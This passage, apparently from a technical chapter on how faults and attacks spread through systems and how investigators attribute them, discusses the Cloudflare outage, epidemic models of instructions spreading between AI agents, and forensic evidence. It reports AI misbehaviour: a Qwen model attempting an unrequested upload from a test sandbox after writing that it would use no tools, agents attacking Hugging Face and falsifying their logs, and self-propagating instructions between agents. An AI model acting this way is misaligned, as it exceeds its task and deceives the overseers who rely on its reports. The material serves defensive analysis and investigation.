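| Shared map to the fleet | One wrong entry reaches 20 drones | Amplified |
| Inspection record to written report | "No defects found" also covers pylons the drone skipped | Hidden |
| Model's answers to training data | One week's mistakes affect every later version | Amplified |

A check usually works best just before an arrow that amplifies a fault. If the map compared new pylon positions with the power company's survey, one check would protect 20 drones.

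*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures these effects in teams of language-model agents. A team answers the same question twice, once with a planted error, and another language model scores how much each agent's input and output changed. The scores are used to estimate how strongly each agent passes an error on. In the simplest version, engineers multiply these strengths along each path and add the products.

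For example, suppose a reading agent passes on 90% of an error and a checking agent passes on 20% of what it receives. If a writing agent uses only the checked text, 18% of the error reaches the report. If it gives equal weight to the checked text and the original, the figure is

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54

The path around the checker triples the error.

Yu and colleagues tested their full method on six team layouts and three models. Its predictions of how strongly each case would respond had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical prediction. They also used the estimates to choose which agent should receive retrieved evidence. Accuracy was an average of 19 percentage points higher than with no retrieval, and token use was 16% higher. That comparison doesn't show how much of the accuracy gain came from choosing the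 right agent.

A graph drawn from design documents can miss unintended connections. Wu and colleagues found that a common tool for testing coding agents put supposedly separate test environments on the same default network. They passed three newly created messages from one environment to another, and disconnecting the receiver from the network stopped the transfer. They also cite an investigation of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. It is still unclear how so many agents found the same board.

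Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages. In the simulated stock market of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), agents sold shares after a false headline, and their sales lowered the price that other agents were watching. The graph therefore needs a box for anything that several agents both change and read, such as a price or a road.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

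Cloudflare carries traffic for a large number of websites. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to judge a request. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of how this file brought down much of its network:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database as part of work to improve security and reliability.
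2. The query that built the feature file didn't specify which part of the database to read. After the change it returned duplicate rows, and the file grew from about 60 features to more than 200.
3. An automatic process sent the file to every machine on the network.
4. The software that routes traffic had room for 200 features. Its newer version couldn't handle the error and crashed, so visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero.
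5. Services that relied on this software began to fail too, including a storage service called Workers KV and a login service called Access.

Cloudflare staff at first suspected an attack, and worried it was another in a recent series that flooded networks with traffic. The network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. This happened because the query produced a new file every five minutes, and the file was bad only if the query ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on outside servers, coincidentally went down at the same time.

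By 13:37 they were confident that the file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped the system from making and distributing new files, and by 14:30 a good file had restored most traffic. The last services recovered at 17:06.

A different check could have stopped the fault at each stage. Cloudflare has since adopted several of these.

| Stage | Check that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The query returned duplicate rows | Test the query under the new permissions, and reject duplicate feature names |
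| The system published an oversized file | Compare the file with the 200-feature limit before release |
| Every machine received it within minutes | Send it to a few machines first, and withdraw it if errors rise |
| The newer routing software crashed | Reject the file and keep using the previous one |
| The older software scored every request zero | Raise an alarm when all scores are suddenly the same |
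| Other services failed | Let them bypass the bot detector, or work without it |

The older software's error was harder for engineers to notice than a crash, but it still did harm because customers who blocked likely bots also blocked real visitors.

In 2026, Cloudflare reported that its machines now keep the last good file if they can't read a new one. If they have no old file, they let traffic through without checking it for bots. This keeps websites online, but an attacker who could corrupt both files would get bots past the detector.

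The checks were not in place soon enough to prevent a second outage. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare's network failed to serve 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes, according to the company's *Code Orange* (2025). A different configuration change triggered this outage, but the software again relied on its input being valid.

### Why the first alarm comes from somewhere else

Cloudflare's staff first investigated Workers KV, although the fault had started three steps upstream. Monitoring usually checks for errors and delays, and the upstream components showed neither. The database had returned the correct results for a badly written query, and the system that built the file had finished its job. Symptoms appeared only where a component couldn't handle the result.

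The delay was much longer at AWS, where customers started getting connection errors from load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, about three hours after engineers had restored the address record. New servers had gone into service before their network settings arrived, so automatic health checks failed on working equipment. The system removed that equipment, returned it when the next check passed, and removed it again. This extra work slowed the checks, which led the system to remove still more capacity. Engineers ended the connection errors by switching off the automatic removal. Hugues and Cancila had warned that a fault detector's false alarms can cause new faults.

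To find the origin of a fault, engineers can list every component with symptoms, trace their dependencies back to whatever they share, and look for the earliest change in that shared part. Cloudflare's Workers KV and Access services and the failing websites all depended on the same routing software. One of that software's inputs was a file that arrived every five minutes, which matched the pattern of failures.

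The status page didn't fit because no arrow led to it from any failing component. A symptom like that can mean a missing arrow, an unrelated fault or an attacker targeting both places. Engineers shouldn't base the diagnosis on it until they know which.

### When a fault grows

Suppose each compromised agent contacts k others, and each of those accepts the bad message with probability p. The average number of new compromised agents that each one produces is

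R = k × p

With eight contacts and p = 0.2, R is 1.6, so the fault tends to grow. The tenth round of spread would add about 110 agents on average. With four contacts, R is 0.8, and the expected total from one start, including the first agent, is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

Outbreaks vary widely around these averages by chance. With four contacts, the first agent has a 41% chance of compromising no other agents, but a few outbreaks reach 20 agents or more. With eight contacts, about 30% of outbreaks still die out.

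The model omits several things that matter in practice:

- Agents run out. In a team of ten, growth stops once most have accepted the message.
- An agent may hear the same message repeatedly, which gives it more chances to accept.
- Agents recover, or people remove them.
- The message may change as agents reword it.
- Agents differ in whom they contact and how easily they accept.
- Agents built on the same model tend to make the same decision.

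The last omission can change the result completely. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents built on one model share blind spots and are less able to correct each other. In the extreme case, R still averages 1.6, but an attack message has a 20% chance of working on every agent and spreading through the whole network, and an 80% chance of working on none.

Differences between agents also affect whether a compromise spreads. Matsuoka gives an example with well-connected agents and more isolated ones. Each well-connected agent compromises an average of 0.75 other well-connected agents and 0.40 isolated ones, while each isolated agent compromises 0.45 other isolated agents and 0.55 well-connected ones. Neither group could sustain the spread alone, but together they have a growth factor of 1.09 because they keep reinfecting each other. An engineer who tested the groups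 separately would wrongly conclude that both were safe.

### What happened in experiments

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, directly measured how likely instructions were to spread between agents. They paired agents, with one in each pair carrying instructions to perform an action and pass the instructions on. After each meeting they erased the agents' conversations but kept their files, then paired each newly affected agent with a fresh one. An automated search had selected messages that spread well, so the measured rates are higher than a typical message would achieve.

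The first carrier passed the instructions on in 61% of meetings. Later carriers did so in 55% of meetings if they had saved the instructions in a file that loads automatically at the start of each session, and in 17% if they had saved them elsewhere. By the formula above, the fault would grow with two contacts per agent with the automatically loaded file and six contacts without it. After a small early drop, the rate stayed nearly constant from one meeting to the next, as the simple model assumes.

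But the rate depended heavily on which model the agents used. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in the agents' standing instructions stopped the spread almost entirely. The messages also failed to spread in a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the message. A single value of p for all AI agents would therefore be meaningless.

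False claims can spread faster than harmful instructions. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim in teams of cooperating agents and recorded how many came to rely on it. They fitted a model that includes recovery. If every agent hears from k others in each round, the claim grows at first when

k × β > δ

where β is the chance that one message persuades an agent and δ is the chance that a persuaded agent drops the claim in a given round. The fitted β was between 0.37 and 0.92, depending on the team's layout, and δ was never above 0.025. The model's final share of persuaded agents was 82% to 100%. The layout with the lowest β still reached 98%, because its agents heard the claim from many others.

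Teams that share work therefore can't count on members to correct one another. Cleaning up affected agents may not be enough either. In the model of *AgentWorm* (2026), where each agent has five contacts per cycle, more than a third of agents stay infected even when operators clean half of them every cycle, because the cleaned agents catch the infection again.

### Containment and its costs

The number of contacts, k, depends on how fast an agent sends messages and how long it stays connected. If an agent contacts eight others an hour, disconnecting it after 30 minutes instead of an hour cuts R from 1.6 to 0.8. Halving its message rate has the same effect. Other measures limit the harm instead of the spread.

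| Measure | What it limits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on authority | What an affected component can do | Blocks unusual but legitimate work, or makes it wait for approval |
| Rate limits | Messages or changes per hour | Slows urgent traffic, especially during recovery |
| Staged updates | How many machines receive a bad update | Delays good updates, including security fixes |
| Separate credentials | What one stolen key opens | More keys to issue, replace and find in an emergency |
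| Clean restart points | How long corrupted data stays in use | Storage and testing, plus valid work done since the last copy |

Releasing updates in stages is difficult for Cloudflare's bot detector, which needs new files every few minutes because bots change tactics quickly. If a staged release took an hour, the detector would always be an hour behind. Checking the file's size automatically takes almost no time, so automatic checks should be strictest for the updates that are released fastest.

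Separate credentials can also lock out the people who have to make repairs. Cloudflare uses its own products to protect its internal tools, so its engineers could lose access to those tools during a network-wide outage. It has since created backup logins for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026. Each backup login is another way in for an attacker, so it needs protection too.

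A limit should stop an action rather than trigger a new one that spreads the fault. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a rule that made agents sell after a 3% loss turned 400 of 450 price shocks into crashes in which the price fell by more than half. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits. Limits that halted the agents worked much better when combined with a fast, rule-based pause on trading that didn't wait for a language model. Together they removed the crashes the agents had caused, but they also caused a few unnecessary halts per hour in calm markets.

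When each simulated agent traded on its own schedule, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs instead of all of them. But 600 agents still crashed it in 97% of runs, so staggering their decisions only raised the number of agents needed for a crash.

### Restarting from a clean point

Restarting a component clears its working memory but usually leaves its files intact. Restarting helped at AWS, where the problem was an overfull queue in memory. It wouldn't have helped Cloudflare while the bad file was still being distributed, because restarted machines would have loaded it again. In the experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the agents had a blank conversation after every restart, but the instructions survived in their files.

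A restart can also destroy evidence, such as an altered weight that exists only in memory. Engineers should therefore work in this order:

1. Stop the source from producing or sending more bad data.
2. Copy the memory, files and logs of the affected components.
3. Choose a saved state from before the fault began.
4. Restore the components in the direction of the arrows, starting furthest upstream.
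5. Let work return gradually, and watch for the original symptom.

The saved state used for recovery has to be older than the fault, which may have begun well before the first alarm. If the false pylon position entered the fleet's map on Monday and a drone nearly hit the pylon on Thursday, Wednesday's copy contains the false position. Sunday's copy does not, but restoring it would lose four days of valid entries, perhaps including one for a new crane beside pylon 9.

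If the map records where each entry came from, engineers can remove only the affected drone's entries and anything calculated from them. Xie and colleagues apply the same idea to agents. Their software tracks where the claims in agents' messages came from and intervenes when a false one starts to spread. It kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. As with an agent's stored memory, tracing works only if the record of a claim's source is kept when the claim is reworded.

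The gradual return in the last step matters because users and programs that have been waiting can overload a restored system. Ten minutes after Cloudflare restored most of its traffic, automatic retries and a backlog of login attempts began to overwhelm its customer dashboard, which took another 50 minutes to recover.

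## Showing that the cause was an attack

Engineers can contain a fault and restore a system without learning whether someone caused it on purpose. The inspection drone that turned back at 50% charge will fly its full route again once a technician resets the return setting to 25%. But if an intruder changed that setting, the intruder may still have access to the fleet.

### What an investigator has to show

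To conclude that an attack caused the behaviour, an investigator needs evidence that:

- someone made a change without authority
- the change produced the behaviour
- innocent explanations don't fit the facts

The drone's log records that the setting changed at 2:10 a.m. The change looks unauthorised if the company has no work order for it and the technician whose account was used denies making it. To test whether the change caused the behaviour, an engineer can set the value back to 50% on a test flight and see whether the drone turns back at the same point. The investigator can also check each innocent explanation, such as a typing mistake or a faulty update. A faulty update should have changed the setting on every drone that received it.

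Skipping any of these checks can lead to a false accusation. Cloudflare's staff at first suspected an attack, but the cause was an authorized change by their own engineers. An intruder can also break into a system that then fails for an unrelated reason.

The parties may disagree about whether an action was authorised. eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* covers a warning from a Chinese government vulnerability database that certain versions of Anthropic's coding agent could send users' location and identity information to remote servers without their consent. Anthropic rejects the word "backdoor" and describes the code as a measure against prohibited access, unauthorised resellers and attempts to copy its model. Both sides accept that the monitoring code existed, so more technical evidence that it existed wouldn't settle the argument. They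 disagree about its purpose and whether Anthropic had the right to run it on users' machines.

Identifying the attacker is a separate task. Proof that someone used a technician's stolen password shows there was an attack, but many people could have stolen or bought the password. Attackers can also route their traffic through another country or copy another group's tools. The company can replace the password and check the other drones without knowing who was responsible.

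### How far one test moves the odds

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the incidents a company investigates is an attack, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. A test flags 95% of attacks and 1% of other incidents. The rule for updating the odds is

odds after the test = odds before × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

A positive result multiplies the odds of an attack by 95, from 1 to 999 to 95 to 999, or a probability of about 8.7%. The probability is still low because ordinary incidents are so common that the 1% the test wrongly flags outnumber the attacks. A positive result from a second, independent test with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 95 again and raises the probability to about 90%.

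The table shows the same calculation for 100,000 incidents, along with two cases in which the tests aren't independent.

| Incidents | Attacks | Other causes | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| First test raises a flag | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Both tests raise a flag, independently | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Both raise a flag, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 90 | 500 | 15% |
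| Both raise a flag because the second always repeats the first | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |

Two tests can be wrong for the same reason if they read the same log. Suppose the log's clock is nine hours slow, so an ordinary login and change at 11 a.m. appear to have happened at 2 a.m. One test looks for changes outside working hours, and the other for logins when the account's owner is off duty. Both raise a flag because of the same clock error, so their agreement isn't evidence of an attack. An attacker who can edit the log can also make both tests miss a real attack.

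The starting odds matter as much as the tests. If the company already knows that someone broke into its update server that week, the starting odds of an attack might be 1 to 19, and a single flag would raise the probability to 83%. A specific innocent explanation can make a flag weaker evidence. The 1% false alarm rate is an average over all ordinary incidents, but the test might flag half of those that involve night-time maintenance. If a maintenance crew was working that night, a flag would multiply the odds by only 1.9.

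How much proof is enough depends on the decision. The cost rule for alarm thresholds applies here too. If replacing all the passwords costs $500 and leaving an intruder in place costs $50,000, the company should replace them whenever the probability of an intruder is above about 1%. Wrongly accusing a supplier of planting a backdoor could do great harm, so even a 90% probability may be too low to justify an accusation.

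### Detectors at both ends of the network

Some monitoring designs aim to separate faults from attacks as they happen. Xue and colleagues pair the usual detector at the controller with their own detector at the machine's end, which checks the arriving commands. Their detector computes the expected commands by running a copy of the controller's program on sensor readings that have not yet crossed the network.

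Suppose the water tank's controller is in another building. If the inlet valve sticks open, the gauge correctly reports a level that the controller's model didn't predict, and the controller's detector raises an alarm. The controller then sends the right command for that level, so the detector at the tank raises no alarm. In a covert attack, the intruder opens the valve and subtracts the extra water from the gauge readings on their way to the controller, so the controller's detector raises no alarm. But the detector at the tank receives the true level and calculates that the command should be to close the valve, while the command that arrives is to open it.

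The first three columns below give the decision rule. The last column gives other causes that would produce the same pattern.

| Detector at the controller | Detector at the machine | Conclusion | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Fault | A forged satellite signal, which deceives the sensor before either detector gets its reading |
| No alarm | Alarm | Stealthy attack | A bug in the controller's program |
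| Alarm | Alarm | Fault and stealthy attack together | A clumsy attack with no fault, or an accidentally garbled command |
| No alarm | No alarm | Neither | An attack small enough to hide in the noise |

Xue and colleagues simulated a drone with a fault, with a covert attack and with both at once, and the alarms matched the rule in all three cases. The rule failed when a fault occurred during a replay attack. The recorded readings hid the fault, so only the detector at the machine raised an alarm. An engineer who stopped the attack without checking for a fault would have put a faulty drone back into service.

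The design makes stealth much harder because an attacker has to satisfy both the machine's model and the controller's model. Xue and colleagues prove that, without noise, no attack that only adds something to the commands and readings can do this in a linear system, where doubling an input doubles its effect. The copy at the machine also needs the controller's target, so the design covers only targets that stay at zero or follow a fixed pattern. This suits a tank that holds one level better than a drone that receives new routes by radio.

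### Three records of one measurement

A second method is for use after the failure and uses software records as well as physical ones. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which was designed for software that manages solar panels, household batteries and other small power sources. The software receives measurements from this equipment and sends commands back. Each measurement leaves three records, one at the device, one in the network packet and one in the software's log.

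The analysis goes as follows:

1. A program starts from the measurement named in the incident report. It traces the data back to where it entered the software and forward to the command that left, then draws the path as a graph.
2. It removes the less important points from the graph. In the example, this cut 57 points to 41.
3. An analyst picks out the paths that relate to the incident.
4. The three records are compared with each other and with a history of normal values.
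5. The analysis follows the value along the path and checks whether each change is one the code should have made.
6. The analyst weighs the results and decides on the cause.

If all three records agree on an abnormal value and the software handled it correctly, the likely cause is a fault. If the packet differs from the device's record, someone may have injected false data on the network. If the value changes unexpectedly inside the software, someone may have tampered with its memory.

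Ahsan and colleagues worked through five cases.

| Case | True cause | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fault | All three records gave a magnitude of about 1,972,302, outside the range of normal values | Fault |
| 2 | False data on the network | The device recorded 1,156,740, while the packet and the software log had 1,430,308 | False data |
| 3 | Memory tampering | The measurements were normal, but a power value inside the software changed unexpectedly | Memory tampering |
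| 4 | Memory tampering during a calculation | All three records agreed on somewhat unusual values, but a power value then changed unexpectedly | Memory tampering |
| 5 | Fault, with one altered packet | The device recorded 1,972,302, while the packet and the software log had 1,896,739 | False data (wrong) |

The fourth case is the best reason to combine the two kinds of evidence. Comparing its three records would have pointed to a fault, because they agreed with each other as they did in the first case. The tampering could be detected only from the path through the software.

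In the fifth case, the equipment had a real fault, and an attacker slightly altered one field of a packet. The analysis correctly detected the tampering but wrongly identified it as the cause of the failure. The device's own record was already far outside the normal range, which should have kept a fault as a possible cause. But the method identifies a fault only when all three records agree, so one altered packet was enough to hide it. An attacker could use this to send investigators after an intruder while the faulty equipment stayed in service.

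The method also treats some accidents as attacks. A failing memory chip can change a value inside the software, and a badly written unit conversion can make two records disagree. The analysis narrows down where the change happened, but the investigator still has to find out whether a person made it.

Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The researchers created the event records themselves and did not compare the method with another, and the analyst's judgement determines the result. Ahsan and colleagues plan to build a larger benchmark with an industry partner.

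### The Qwen upload attempt

On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that a Chinese model had tried to send data to Beijing from a closed test environment. The model was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba had released in August for anyone to download. According to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, the model attempted the upload just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

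*Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model was asked to write a rule to detect malware that is downloaded with curl, a common file-transfer program, and then run. Instead, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address. The upload failed because the environment had no route to the internet. Cohere noticed the attempt only because it could see blocked calls.

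The upload was harmless. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, reports that the command contained a fixed piece of text, not the file list or the network settings. Such behaviour occurred in fewer than 1 in 100,000 calls, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere repeated the prompt.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was a leftover from training or a deliberate way to call home. A leftover is plausible because Alibaba may have trained the model in environments that stored files on its own cloud. Some developers suggested that the model was imitating an attack to test its rule. Franzen points out that this fits poorly, since the rule was about downloading and running a program, but the model tried to upload something.

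Cohere has a commercial interest in the story because it competes with Alibaba for business customers, and its post promotes its own security practices. It published no results for other models under the same conditions, so its report doesn't show whether Qwen is unusual. It also hasn't established who controlled the storage address. When Franzen's publication, VentureBeat, checked later, the address didn't exist, though it might have existed during the test.

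Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own command and had it write the rest hundreds of times. Constantin reports that adding the option that saves a download to disk raised the share of completions containing a web address from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist from 0.5% to 23%. Because a small change in the supplied text had such a large effect, these percentages are a poor guide to the model's unprompted behaviour.

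Three days after Cohere's report, the security company Check Point published *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), for which it replayed the moment 64 times. Check Point also has an interest, since it sells security products for AI agents. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, explains that each replay began after the test text and just before the destination. The model named 52 different hosts, some of them invalid or apparently local. In another experiment, which started earlier in the command, swapping the order of two transfer programs changed how often the model went on to use curl.

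A backdoor built to collect data needs an address that its owner controls. If the model had memorised one, that address should have appeared in most of the 64 replays. The variety of hosts is evidence against a fixed destination, at least in this context. It is weaker evidence against a backdoor that only makes the model more likely to upload data, or one that chooses its destination in some other way.

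The replays also can't measure how often the model starts an upload, because each replay began partway through the command. Measuring that would require fresh runs from the original task. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing at least one upload in 64 fresh runs is about 0.06%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 runs.

Replaying the same fragment on other companies' models would take fewer resources and could be more informative. If those models often produced addresses on their own makers' clouds, the Alibaba address would be weak evidence of a backdoor. It would be about equally likely with or without one, so it would multiply the odds by about 1.

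Nobody has found a planted change in Qwen's weights or training data that would explain the upload. Wes concludes that the evidence supports a finding of an unsafe attempted action but does not prove a backdoor. He still advises against giving the model broad autonomy until someone has investigated further, which is consistent with his conclusion because restricting an agent's uploads does little harm if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

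### Evidence to preserve

Cohere released the model's recorded steps, the raw tokens and a script, which made it possible to replay the Qwen incident. Raw tokens matter because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, and the model may respond differently to each. But the published record ends before the result of the upload call, as Cornelißen notes, so outsiders can't check that part of the account.

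An operator should decide what to save before anything goes wrong.

| Evidence | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The weights that were in use, as well as their hash | What changed, and does the change cause the behaviour? |
| The exact inputs, including raw tokens and original pictures | Was there a trigger or a planted instruction? |
| Random seeds, the position in the random sequence, and software versions | Does the behaviour recur under the same conditions? |
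| Working memory and stored entries, with their sources | When did a false belief or instruction enter the system? |
| Tool calls with their arguments and results, including blocked calls | What did the system actually do? |
| Settings, logins and work orders | Who made the change, and did they have authority? |
| Copies of the logs held outside the system | Has someone altered the system's own records? |

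A hash can prove that the weights differ from the approved version but not how they differ, so engineers should copy the altered weights before reloading the approved model.

Logs need protection from the system they describe. Investigators of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident found some of the agents' records falsified. One defence is to chain the log entries together with hashes:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

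Here H is the hash function, and each new hash hₙ covers both the latest entry and the previous hash. Suppose the log sends its newest hash every minute to a separate computer that the system can't write to. If an intruder later rewrites entry 500, every hash from that point on will change and no longer match the saved copies. The intruder could still alter entries added since the log last sent a hash.

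Chaining protects an entry only after someone has written it. If an agent writes a false account of its own actions, the chain preserves it. That is another reason for the software around the model to write the log. In the Qwen case, a record of only the model's reasoning would have indicated that it used no tools.

The clocks also have to agree. Ahsan and colleagues expect a reading to appear first at the device, then on the network and then in the software log. If those steps take 50 milliseconds and the clocks differ by two seconds, an investigator can't tell from the timestamps where a false value first appeared.

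### From anomaly to demonstrated subversion

The scale below uses the drone that turned back early as its example. Each step requires its own evidence and the evidence from the steps above it.

| Step | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained anomaly | An alarm, or behaviour that nobody can account for | The drone flies home with half its charge left |
| Confirmed anomaly | A second record from a separate source | The ground station's log also shows the early return, and the battery voltage was normal |
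| Established cause | The behaviour stops when engineers undo a change and returns when they restore it | The drone turns back early with the setting at 50% but not at 25% |
| Unauthorised change | Access records, and confirmation from the people with authority | There was no work order, and the technician's account logged in from an unfamiliar computer |
| Demonstrated attack | Evidence that rules out mistakes, software bugs and misunderstood instructions | The same login changed two more drones and then tried to delete the log entries |
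| Demonstrated subversion | Evidence that the change serves someone else's ends | None of the three drones now reaches the far end of the line, where thieves have been stealing copper cable |

Without the evidence in the last row, the attack could still be sabotage by someone who only wanted the drones to work badly.

The Qwen case is still near the top of the scale. Cohere recorded an upload attempt and released part of the record, but nobody has established what caused the attempt. The fifth power-system case shows why an investigator can't skip a step. There was good evidence of an unauthorised change to a packet, but undoing it would not have repaired the equipment.
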